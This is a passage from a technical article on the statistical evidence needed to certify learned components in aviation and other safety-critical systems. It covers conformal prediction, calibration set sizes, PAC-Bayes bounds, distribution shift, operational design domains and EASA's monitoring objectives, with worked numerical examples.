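If the scores are continuous, the coverage of the installed predictor follows a beta distribution, in this case Beta(990, 10). Its miss rate averages 1%, but 90% of the time it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%, and it is above 1% for 46% of calibration sets. The spread is proportionally wider at 0.1%, the smallest miss rate the data allow. The threshold is then the largest of the 999 scores, and the predictor's miss rate exceeds 0.1% if every calibration score falls in the lowest 99.9% of the distribution. This has probability $0.999^{999}$,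 or 37%. The miss rate has a 5% chance of being at least three times the intended one.

Luo and colleagues measured this scatter on recorded driving data, using 100 random splits into calibration and test sets. They report variances between 0.00096 and 0.0024 in the miss rate and consider them very low. But variance is in squared units, so their variance of 0.0014 at a target of 6% corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation is 3.1 points, which is larger than the target. Some of the scatter comes from the test sets, which were also small, but the results don't support their conclusion that the miss rates cluster closely around the target.

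Whether the average is good enough depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues argue that it suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where failures may be correlated. An aircraft manufacturer is in the same position as the company, because every aeroplane of the type would carry the same threshold. The FAA's limits are also average probabilities without a confidence level, but the FAA averages over the flight hours of one type of aeroplane, and an unlucky threshold would affect all of those hours.

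### A guarantee for the installed predictor

The remedy is to choose a higher position in the ranking. Vovk proved the resulting guarantee in 2012, and it has the same two layers of probability as a bound from a held-out test. If the team picks the threshold so that $j$ of the $n$ calibration scores lie above it, the chance that the installed predictor's miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

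$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

Statisticians call this training-conditional or calibration-conditional coverage. With 999 scores and $\varepsilon=1\%$, leaving nine scores above the threshold gives a 46% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%. Leaving four above it reduces that chance to 2.9%. A team that wants 95% confidence therefore sets the threshold at the 995th score instead of the 990th, which lowers the average miss rate to 0.5%.

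The same sum appears in the Clopper–Pearson equation for a test with $j$ failures. For $j=0$ it equals $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the zero-failure bound, so the smallest usable calibration set has exactly as many samples as a failure-free test needs.

| Permitted miss rate | Calibration points, on average over calibration sets | Calibration points, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 99 | 299 |
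| $10^{-3}$ | 999 | 2,995 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 99,999 | 300,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 million | 30 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion | 3 billion |

The values in the middle column are about a third of those in the last column only because they hold with 63% confidence instead of 95%. Conformal prediction adds a calibration step that cannot reject the network. If the network makes large errors, this step raises the threshold until the prediction sets are wide enough, whereas the same network would fail a held-out test.

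Some published formulas need far more data than the table shows. Lindemann and colleagues give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the level $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$, where $1-\beta$ is the confidence. For a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, this version gives a finite threshold only above about 15,000 calibration points. A second version, better suited to small miss rates, needs about 1,600, and the exact sum needs 299.

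The same inequality explains a claim by Luo and colleagues that conformal prediction needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, while ordinary statistical learning needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a 5% miss rate, conformal prediction needs 19 dangerous examples and Hoeffding's inequality about 600, but an exact binomial calculation needs only 59. The 30 dangerous examples they ask about are enough to guarantee a 5% miss rate on average, but not with 95% confidence.

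*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) compares the average guarantee with PAC-Bayes bounds. In a simple simulated problem, the researchers calibrated many conformal failure predictors for a 5% miss rate, each on a different data set. The average miss rate was below 5%, as guaranteed, but many individual predictors exceeded it. With PAC-Bayes, the team can make such predictors as rare as it likes by lowering $\delta$. Farid and colleagues consider this hard to achieve with conformal prediction, and say that a version that achieves it is computationally intractable outside very simple settings. For split conformal prediction, however, moving from the 990th score to the 995th is enough to make such predictors rare.

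PAC-Bayes can also bound missed crashes and false alarms together, which a higher threshold doesn't do. The usual conformal warning system limits only missed crashes and leaves false alarms to be measured afterwards. Farid and colleagues used PAC-Bayes to train a network that monitors a drone's depth camera and lands the drone before it hits an obstacle. They trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and computed the combined bound on another 10,000. In ordinary environments the bound was 12.8% and the actual error in simulation was 10.1%. When they hid obstacles behind other obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the error was 12.5%.

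Farid and colleagues then flew a real drone 15 times in each setting. Across the 30 flights, the network predicted all 11 that would have ended in a crash and gave three false alarms, one in the ordinary setting and two with hidden obstacles. With no misses in 11 cases, the miss rate is at most 24% with 95% confidence.

### From coverage to failure probability

A prediction set can cause harm only through how the system uses it. If a controller always chooses an action that would be safe for every answer in the set, it can act unsafely only when the true answer is outside the set, so $p$ is at most the miss rate. Using coverage as evidence for a safety target therefore depends as much on the controller as on the statistics.

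Lindemann and colleagues give an example with a simulated robot that must, with 95% probability, come within 0.6 units of two places whose positions it knows only from a noisy sensor. They score each calibration example by the larger of the two sensor errors, so a single threshold $C$ covers both places. The planner steers the robot to within $0.6-C$ of each measured position. If the sensor is off by at most $C$, the robot ends up within 0.6 of the true position. They repeated the calibration and one test 500 times for each of three calibration set sizes, and the sensor errors stayed within $C$ in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases.

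The bound on $p$ can be much too pessimistic, because a miss is not always hazardous. If the estimated distance to the sign is off by 3.3 metres, the interval misses the true distance, but the error causes no harm if the aircraft has ten metres to spare. An assessor can accept this looseness because it overstates the risk.

Wide sets are more of a problem, because there may be no action that is safe for every answer in the set. If $C$ exceeded 0.6 in the robot example, the planner would have no solution. A set that contains both "No Entry" and "no sign" is harmless if the system only warns the crew, who can look for themselves. But if the system brakes on its own, it could stop the aircraft on an active runway because of a sign that isn't there.

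Stricter targets make the sets wider, sometimes abruptly. Suppose the distance network mistakes another object for the sign in one image out of 10,000 and is then wrong by 60 metres. At a miss rate of 1%, these errors lie above the threshold, and the interval stays at 3.2 metres on either side. At a miss rate of $10^{-5}$, the threshold has to include most of them, so every interval extends 60 metres on either side, even for clear images. The detector only has to recognize signs up to 85 metres away, so such an interval would be almost useless to the controller.

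Coverage also applies to one input at a time, so a 99% rate per image doesn't limit how often all twelve images of the same sign go wrong together. The average miss rate per image had the same problem. The team can solve this as Lindemann and colleagues did for the two places, by scoring each encounter by its largest error. The calibration set then has to contain 999 encounters.

### Runway boxes with 70% coverage

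Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Airbus, applied conformal prediction to a landing system in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. In that system, a detector draws a box around the runway, the software crops the image to that box, a second model finds the runway's corners, and the software calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, corners may be missing, and the position becomes unreliable when fewer than three are visible.

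They trained two small detectors of the YOLO family on 11,546 synthetic images and ran the conformal experiments on a fifth of a test set of 2,315 synthetic and real images. The score was how far the true runway extended beyond the predicted box, measured separately for each of the four sides. Their target coverage was 70%. Because an error on any side counts as a failure, they divided the permitted 30% error rate equally, allowing 7.5% per side.

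The unmodified detectors scored 97% and 98% on mean average precision, the usual measure of accuracy, which only requires the predicted box to overlap the true one sufficiently. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding the conformal margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, raised the scores to between 53% and 57%. The margins made the boxes 11% to 16% larger in linear size, and between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway. The excess over 70% probably comes from dividing the error rate among the sides, which is cautious because one bad box often fails on several sides at once.

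The result helps a designer because it exposes a defect that the standard accuracy score had hidden and repairs much of it with few drawbacks. It is weak evidence for a safety target, however. The system may still cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten. For a miss rate of $10^{-3}$ per image, each side of the box could have a miss rate of at most $2.5\times10^{-4}$, which requires at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the entire test set. The coverage figure also counts only predicted boxes. If the detector doesn't find the runway, there is no box to enlarge, and the figure doesn't include the failure. Zouzou and colleagues also warn that the guarantee requires calibration images that match the conditions of use.

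### Warning systems calibrated on dangerous cases

Wide sets are less of a problem when the output is a warning, because there are only two possible answers and including both results in a false alarm. Luo and colleagues designed a warning system for drivers. An existing model predicts where the surrounding vehicles will move, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to the nearest one falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold only on situations that turned out to be dangerous, so the guarantee applies only to such situations. With $M$ calibration examples, at most a share $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$ of dangerous situations passes without a warning.

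The experiments used two sets of recorded drives. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and supplied 50 to 70 dangerous examples. The other set, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, supplied about 50. Vehicles in the same scene move in related ways, so the experiments used one randomly chosen trajectory from each scene. The average miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting tested, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

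The calibration uses only dangerous situations, so a team can collect them deliberately. The guarantee still holds if danger becomes more or less frequent, but not if the dangerous situations themselves change.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. In the simulations, the pilot applies full rudder in one direction for a second, then in the other for a second. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the monitor compares this prediction with the nearest safe and the nearest unsafe example from earlier simulations. It uses a form of full conformal prediction, which is practical here because a nearest-neighbour model needs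 no retraining.

They calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe simulated flights, repeated this with ten different data sets, and tested on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than most alternatives they tried, but not fewer than a simpler monitor that compared the predicted acceleration directly with the 0.5 g limit. Their method is meant for cases where no such simple limit exists. They tested only in simulation, and the warning comes a quarter of a second before the failure, whereas Pai allows a pilot three seconds to react.

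With 50 unsafe examples, neither system can guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. Such a guarantee can still be useful, because the miss rate applies only when danger arises. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses 2% of such situations, danger occurs without a warning at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ per hour, which is twice the limit for a major failure condition. This calculation needs separate evidence that dangerous situations occur only once in 1,000 hours, and it assumes that the crew can always escape when the warning comes in time.

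### Groups hidden in the average

Calibrating only on dangerous cases avoids a problem that Farid and colleagues demonstrate with a simple example. In it, 12.5% of cases are failures, and no observation makes a failure more likely than a success. The predictor with the lowest overall error therefore never predicts a failure, so it is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. More data doesn't help, because this predictor is already the best one by the chosen measure.

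Coverage has the same weakness. Suppose 1% of the signs are half hidden by snow, and the distance network is off by more than 3.2 metres on exactly those signs. The predictor then has 99% coverage overall but none on the snowy signs. The ranking argument doesn't rule this out, because it treats all images alike.

A team can fix this for groups that it names in advance by sorting the calibration images into categories, such as snow, rain, dusk and daylight, and computing a separate threshold for each. The ranking argument then applies within each category. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and Luo and colleagues used it with danger as the category. They also want a warning system whose 95% guarantee holds whether or not it is raining, but leave that to future work because the method would have to work with very little data.

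Each category needs its own full calibration set. For a miss rate of $10^{-3}$ in each of 20 conditions, the minimum rises from 999 images to 19,980. If the team photographs signs as it encounters them and only 1% are half covered in snow, it will need to photograph about 100,000 signs to collect 999 snowy ones. The method also gives no guarantee for a group that nobody thought of, such as signs seen through a cracked lens.

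### Using conformal prediction to estimate a failure rate

Some engineers have used conformal prediction to show how often a complete controller fails. They run the controller many times, score each run by whether it ends in an unsafe state, and apply the training-conditional guarantee. Coppola and Mazo argue that this reasoning is invalid and show why with a calibration set of two runs.

Let $b$ be the unknown probability that a run is unsafe, and score each run 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The threshold is the smaller of the two scores. If at least one run was safe, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set contains only "safe". If both runs were unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe". By Vovk's theorem, the set has a miss rate of at most $E$ with probability at least $E^2$, which is 64% for $E=0.8$.

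Suppose one of the two runs was unsafe, so that the set contains only "safe". This set misses whenever a new run is unsafe, so its miss rate is $b$. The theorem doesn't justify concluding from this set that $b$ is at most 0.8 with 64% confidence. If $b$ is really 0.9, that conclusion is false every time the set contains only "safe". The theorem still holds, but only because both runs are unsafe 81% of the time, and the set then contains both answers, so it can't miss but carries no information.

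This is why Coppola and Mazo prefer binomial intervals, though they don't rule out that another form of conformal prediction could work. They make this criticism of three 2024 papers on the safety of learned controllers and autonomous systems. They also object that Lin and Bansal, in one of these papers, let the theorem's error rates depend on the calibration results, although the theorem requires fixing them beforehand.

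The theorem doesn't estimate $b$, the probability that a run is unsafe, but the conclusion that $b$ is at most 0.8 with 64% confidence is less wrong than it looks. At that confidence level, the Clopper–Pearson method gives upper limits of 0.4, 0.8 and 1 after zero, one and two unsafe runs out of two. If $b$ is 0.9, the limit is correct only when both runs are unsafe, which happens 81% of the time, more than the stated 64%. The confidence belongs to the whole procedure, including the occasions when the limit is 1. The danger is that an engineer discards an uninformative set and calibrates again until the set contains only "safe". The claim that $b$ is at most 0.8 would then be made every time, even when $b$ is higher.

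The same distinction applies to Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. They certify a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. If $k$ of $N$ runs end in a collision or off the road, they state that the probability of a safe run follows the distribution Beta($N-k$, $k+1$). They derive this by setting the conformal miss rate to $(k+1)/(N+1)$, a value they know only after counting the failures. Coppola and Mazo object to the same step in Lin and Bansal's paper.

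The resulting number is nevertheless correct. One of their controllers failed in 2 of 50 runs. The formula gives Beta(48, 3), and 5% of that distribution lies below 87.9%, so the upper limit on the failure probability is 12.1%. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for two failures in 50 runs is also 12.1%. The two limits always agree because the beta distribution and the binomial sum express the same quantity. In conformal prediction, the team fixes the rank and the miss rate varies with the calibration set, whereas in a safety test the boundary between safe and unsafe is fixed and the number of failures varies.

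The error is in the interpretation. Only a Bayesian analysis could give a distribution for the probability of a safe run, and the prior that produces this curve puts most of its weight on controllers that almost never succeed. An assessor who receives such a certificate can ignore the conformal derivation and recompute the limit from $N$ and $k$.

Tabbara and colleagues also used conformal prediction inside the controller, with less predictable results. A learned function estimates how safe the next state will be, calibration subtracts a margin from the estimate, and the car switches to a cautious driving policy when the result falls to zero. The car failed in 46% of runs without this filter. When the filter was set to a miss rate of 6% per state, five separately trained versions failed in between 2% and 22% of runs, and the version with the largest margin did worst. Lowering the miss rate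 should have made the car safer, but the failure rate didn't fall steadily. Tabbara and colleagues give two likely reasons. They made only 50 runs per setting, and a larger margin makes the car switch earlier, which puts the cautious policy in situations that were rare in its training.

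## Checking that operation resembles the test

Held-out tests, generalization bounds and conformal prediction all assume that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the data they use. A slight difference between the two distributions hardly matters if the claimed error rate is 1%, but if the claimed rate is one in a billion, a difference that nobody would notice can make the true failure probability thousands of times higher.

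### The distance between test and operation

Statisticians measure such a difference with the total variation distance. With $P$ for the distribution of the test data and $Q$ for the distribution in operation, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of inputs $A$:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)| .$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. The inputs on which the model fails are one such set, so its failure probability can't change by more than the distance:

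$$p_{\text{operation}}\le p_{\text{test}}+d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality can be exact, as it is for the detector that fails only on the half-covered sign. Winter raised the probability of that image from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowered the combined probability of the other three by 0.09. The distance is therefore 0.09, the same as the rise in the failure probability. An assessor can therefore improve on the inequality only by knowing something about where the model fails.

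The same term has to be added to a conformal miss rate or to a bound from training data. For a target of $10^{-9}$, the distance has to be below $10^{-9}$ even if the model's failure probability in the test conditions is zero.

A landing system, for example, has to work once per flight. If a certain kind of fog occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 but never in the test data, and the system fails on 10% of flights with that fog, the fog adds $10^{-4}\times0.1=10^{-5}$ to the failure probability per flight, whatever the test showed.

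| Failure probability in test conditions | Failure probability in operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $1.01\times10^{-3}$ | 1.01 |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2 |
| $10^{-7}$ | $1.01\times10^{-5}$ | 101 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1.0001\times10^{-5}$ | 10,001 |

This failure can arise only during landing, so the FAA's limits apply per flight. The failure probability from fog alone equals the limit for a major condition and is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Cutting the model's failure probability in clear weather a hundredfold, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$, would lower the total by only 1%.

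An engineer could try to check the distance by comparing inputs recorded in operation with the test data. These inputs need no labels, so each costs less than a test case, but just as many are needed. Suppose operation differs from the test only by a new condition that occurs with probability $\varepsilon$. No comparison can detect the condition if it is absent from the recordings, so by the zero-failure bound, a 95% chance of detecting it takes at least $3/\varepsilon$ inputs, or three billion for $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$.

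### Conditions that nobody has recorded

The fog could be missing from the data because the team drew flights at random from the whole network and happened to miss it, or because they recorded only at airports where this fog never occurs. Statistics can limit the first risk but not the second.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the conditions that do not appear in a sample. Good and Turing found a simple way to estimate it. With $N_1$ for the number of conditions that appear exactly once among $n$ flights, their estimate is

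$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If $N_1$ conditions appear exactly once in a sample of $n$ flights, a flight removed at random has probability $N_1/n$ of having a condition that appears in none of the remaining flights. The probability that one more flight meets a new condition is roughly the same. For example, if 30 conditions appear exactly once in 10,000 flights, about 0.3% of future flights will meet a condition that the data do not contain.

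Even if no condition appears exactly once, the missing mass can still be above zero. A condition with probability $3/n$ has a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample. Ruling out unseen conditions with a probability of $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about three billion flights, as many as the failure-free test. The number falls to 300 million if the team knows that the system fails on at most a tenth of the flights in unseen conditions, but evidence for that would be hard to find.

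The estimate also depends on what counts as a condition. If every image is its own condition, each appears once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If "fog" is a single condition, the estimate is much lower, but images of thin mist then count as covering dense fog. The team needs reason to think the model handles all inputs in a category about equally well.

### Measured drops

The most recent example comes from power grids, whose operators must make sure that the network would survive the loss of any single line. Fully calculating the effect of every possible outage is slow, so they score the outages with a quick linear approximation and skip the full calculation for those that look safe. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) used conformal calibration on historical data to set the threshold for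 skipping, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. Under heavier loads, that share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of the three test grids.

The threshold still worked on the third grid because the approximation continued to separate safe outages from dangerous ones. A change in the inputs is therefore most harmful when it also changes what a given score means.

Performance can fall even when nobody intends the data to shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new ImageNet test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to models having adapted to the old test set. A drop of that size would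 be a serious problem for any of the aviation targets.

Runway detectors may face a larger change, because developers often train them on synthetic images but use them with a real camera. A single score for a test set that mixes synthetic and real images, like that of Zouzou and colleagues, is weak evidence about real runways, because all the failures could be in the real images. If one image in twenty is real, a 1% failure rate on the whole set could mean a 20% failure rate on the real images.

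An assessor should therefore ask for separate results on real images. EASA prefers real-world test data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. It also warns that the cameras used in development may differ from those used in operation, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

### Correcting for a known shift

The factor of twenty is an example of a bound on the density ratio, which compares how probable the same input is in operation and in the test. If no input is more than $B$ times as probable in operation, so that $Q(x)\le B\,P(x)$ for every $x$, then

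$$p_{\text{operation}}=\sum_x\mathbf 1_f(x)\,Q(x)\le B\sum_x\mathbf 1_f(x)\,P(x)=B\,p_{\text{test}} .$$

This bound multiplies the test result instead of adding to it, so a small failure probability stays small. For the half-covered sign in winter, $B$ is 10. To support a limit of $10^{-5}$, the team has to show a failure probability of at most $10^{-6}$ in the test, which takes three million trials without a failure instead of 300,000. The test data contain no fog, so $B$ is infinite in that case and the bound does not help.

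A team can keep $B$ small by how it collects data. If it lists $K$ conditions and tests equally often in each, every condition makes up $1/K$ of the test. A condition's share of operation can't exceed 1, so $B$ is at most $K$ however the weather changes. With 20 conditions, a test for the major limit grows from 300,000 trials to six million. The team still has to assume that the list is complete and that, within each condition, the test images resemble those in operation.

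Weighted conformal prediction corrects a prediction set in a similar way. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that some inputs become more or less common while the relation between an input and its true answer stays the same. Each calibration score $s_i$ gets the weight $w(x_i)=Q(x_i)/P(x_i)$, and the threshold for a new input $x$ is the smallest $t$ for which

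$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}\ge1-\alpha .$$

If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. For example, the network that estimates the distance to a sign has 999 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 1%, so the ordinary threshold is the 990th smallest score. The network makes its largest errors on the ten images that show snowy signs. If snow becomes ten times as common, so that it affects 10% of signs, this threshold gives a miss rate of about 9%.

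With weighting, each snowy image counts 10 and each other image 0.91. The threshold then rises to the largest of the 999 scores, which restores the guarantee but widens the intervals. The correction only just works. If snow became eleven times as common instead of ten, the interval for every snowy sign would be infinite, because ten snowy examples would be too few to offset the weight of a new one.

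The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, and it requires the true density ratio. Weather records may give a good estimate of how often it snows, but Manoharan points out that the ratio is unknown when a new controller changes the conditions in which the system operates. Airfield crews could change those conditions too if they began to taxi faster because they trusted the warning system.

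### Guarantees when the shift is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage a conformal predictor can lose when the data drift. The team fixes a weight $w_i$ for each calibration point in advance, usually a larger one for recent data. With $d_i$ for the total variation distance between the distribution of point $i$ and that of the new input, independent data give

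$$\Pr(\text{covered})\ge1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_i,\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose dirt building up on a lens shifts the image distribution by 0.1% a week. If a team calibrates on 999 images spread evenly over the past year, their average distance from the current distribution is 2.65%, and coverage can fall by 5.3 percentage points. If it uses only the images from the last four weeks, coverage falls by at most 0.5 points, but only 77 images remain, too few to support a miss rate below 1.3%.

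The formula helps with this choice, but it is hard to use as proof because it requires the distances $d_i$, which nobody can measure to within $10^{-5}$, let alone $10^{-9}$, without the enormous samples described earlier.

Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every prediction:

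$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next set. For any sequence of inputs, however they change, the average over $T$ predictions satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

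With a target of 1% and $\gamma=0.005$, the right side is $199/T$, so it takes 199,000 predictions to guarantee an average within 0.1 percentage points of the target. This method controls only the long-run average and gives no limit for a particular landing or afternoon.

The average miss rate can match the target even when the predictor is useless. Suppose the aircraft enters fog in which every finite interval misses the true distance. After two misses, $\alpha_t$ has fallen from 1% to 0.01%, which is too low for 999 calibration scores to support, so the intervals become infinite. Each infinite interval counts as correct and raises $\alpha_t$ slightly, until an interval is finite again and misses. The predictor settles into a cycle of one miss followed by 99 infinite intervals, so its miss rate is exactly 1%.

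Manoharan found a related failure on the largest of the three grids. Under stress, the quick approximation predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that would overload a line. No threshold on its score could exclude these missed outages, so the adaptive method could not bring the share of dangerous outages among those skipped below about 50%, against a limit of 15%.

An aircraft manufacturer would also have trouble using the method because it requires the true answer after every prediction, and nobody measures the distance to each sign during taxiing. In addition, EASA doesn't currently accept systems that continue to learn in operation, which might rule out a threshold that adjusts itself.

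### Fresh audits in operation

For each operating point, the grid method that worked draws a new random sample of the possible outages and calculates their true effects in full. It then tries increasingly permissive thresholds. It accepts a threshold if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of dangerous outages below it is within the budget, and it stops at the first threshold that fails. The operator calculates the effects of every outage above the last accepted threshold and skips the rest.

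The guarantee does not depend on any resemblance between past and present, because the audited outages come from the present situation. With $k$ dangerous outages among $m$ audited ones below the threshold, the condition is

$$U_\delta(k,m)\le\alpha ,$$

where $U_\delta$ is the same upper limit that an assessor computes after a held-out test. At 95% confidence and a budget of 15%, the smallest audit that can pass has 19 outages, none of them dangerous. Manoharan compares eight audit sizes in each window and divides $\delta$ by eight to allow for the choice, which raises the number to 32. The method kept the share of dangerous outages within the budget on all three grids and saved between 29% and 75% of the full calculations. If the quick approximation is poor, the operator has to calculate more outages, but the guarantee still holds.

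Each window gets its own guarantee at a stated confidence level, which is much stronger than a guarantee on the long-run average. The guarantee still only limits a rate, so it does not establish that any particular skipped outage is safe. It also covers only overheated lines and assumes the full calculation is correct.

A grid operator can calculate the true answer before acting, but on an aircraft, a missed sign comes to light only when someone reviews the recording. An audit of flights therefore puts an upper bound on the failure rate over the past month, and that bound holds for the next month only if conditions stay the same.

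For the braking system, the limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ per sign requires 14,977 audited encounters without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year passes about 125,000 signs a month, so reviewers would have to check one encounter in eight to reach that number in a month. For a major failure condition, with a limit of $2\times10^{-6}$ per sign, they would need 1.5 million encounters, which is all the signs the fleet passes in a year. For a hazardous condition, the fleet would need a century to collect enough encounters.

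### What the operational design domain can exclude

Manufacturers can also try to keep unfamiliar conditions from reaching the component by limiting its operational design domain. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographical boundary as possible parameters. EASA also includes sensor properties, such as contrast or blur from vibration. It allows one parameter's range to depend on another, so a domain might permit rain by day but not by night.

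Excluding fog from the domain removes its contribution of $10^{-5}$ only if the system reliably recognises fog and hands over to the pilots. A monitor that misses the fog on one foggy flight in 100 leaves a contribution of $10^{-7}$. Reducing it to $10^{-9}$ requires a monitor that misses at most one foggy flight in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 foggy flights without a miss. Collecting them would take 300 million flights at this fog's natural frequency. This becomes realistic if the team can seek out fog, or if the system can use the visibility measurements that many airports already make.

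The domain also doesn't limit how often each permitted condition occurs, so an assessor needs frequencies as well as ranges, as Pai argued.

It is still unclear how developers should choose the parameters. EASA expects industry standards to settle this and wants experts to review the list of parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that proposes its own method, criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers. If the experts overlook a parameter, neither the data collection nor the monitor will cover it.

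### Checking the data against the domain

Under objective DM-07, EASA asks applicants to verify that their data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and representative. One suggested check for completeness divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts the data points in every combination. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 9.8 million combinations, so 300,000 images would leave at least 97% of the combinations empty. Many of these may be impossible or harmless, but someone has to decide which. EASA acknowledges that the assessment usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

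Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which projects the data onto two or three dimensions so that engineers can plot it and look for gaps. The plot can reveal that a team has hardly any images from dusk, but it is unlikely to show fog that affects one image in 10,000.

Representativeness means that the team drew the data independently from the right distribution. For a single parameter such as brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test compares two cumulative curves, which show the share of images below each brightness level. With $n$ images and a known expected curve, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the curves are more than about $1.36/\sqrt n$ apart at some point.

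For 10,000 images, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. Even if every foggy image were brighter than all the others, removing them would shift the curve by only 0.01 percentage points. Detecting a shift that small would take almost 200 million images. This test can expose a badly biased collection, but passing it does not support a claim about rare conditions.

Images have too many properties to compare one by one, so EASA also describes a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The applicant has to show that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data. This does not require labels for individual images, but it does require examples of unsuitable data. A discriminator that correctly rejects snow and fog in testing may still accept other unsuitable data, such as images from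 a cracked lens.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), states that any performance guarantee requires inputs to come from the distribution identified during development. An out-of-distribution detector tries to check this while the system runs and raises an alarm when an input seems to come from outside that distribution. EASA expects detection to be fairly simple for inputs with few dimensions, such as a table of altitudes and speeds, and much harder for images.

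With $u$ for the share of inputs outside the domain, $m$ for the share of these that the detector misses, and $f$ for the model's failure rate on the missed ones, the failure probability is at most

$$p_{\text{operation}}\le p_{\text{inside}}+u\,m\,f ,$$

provided the system stays safe after every alarm. The fog example has $u=10^{-4}$ and $f=0.1$. A detector that catches 90% of the fog reduces the added risk from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it is still a thousand times the catastrophic limit. The formula also requires a value of $m$ for conditions that nobody has thought of, and no test can supply one.

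False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number but delays the response in a system that has 1.2 seconds to find a sign.

The images that the detector flags as unfamiliar may also not be the ones the model gets wrong. The model may correctly handle a newly painted runway that sets off the alarm, and it may fail on a familiar-looking image because a shadow falls across the sign. The detector protects against a shift in the inputs, but the failure rate inside the domain must still be supported by separate evidence.

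### Monitoring in service

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says authorities should ask, among other things, how the applicant will detect and manage data drift after deployment. The concept paper has two objectives for this. Under SA-02, applicants have to identify which data the system must record to reveal deteriorating performance and to check the design assumptions, including those about the operational design domain. Under SA-03, they define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests doing this through the existing system of mandatory maintenance checks.

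The target affects how quickly monitoring could reveal a violation. The table shows the number of failures expected each year in a fleet that flies three million hours.

| Severity | Failures per year at the limit | Failures per year at ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,000 | 30,000 |
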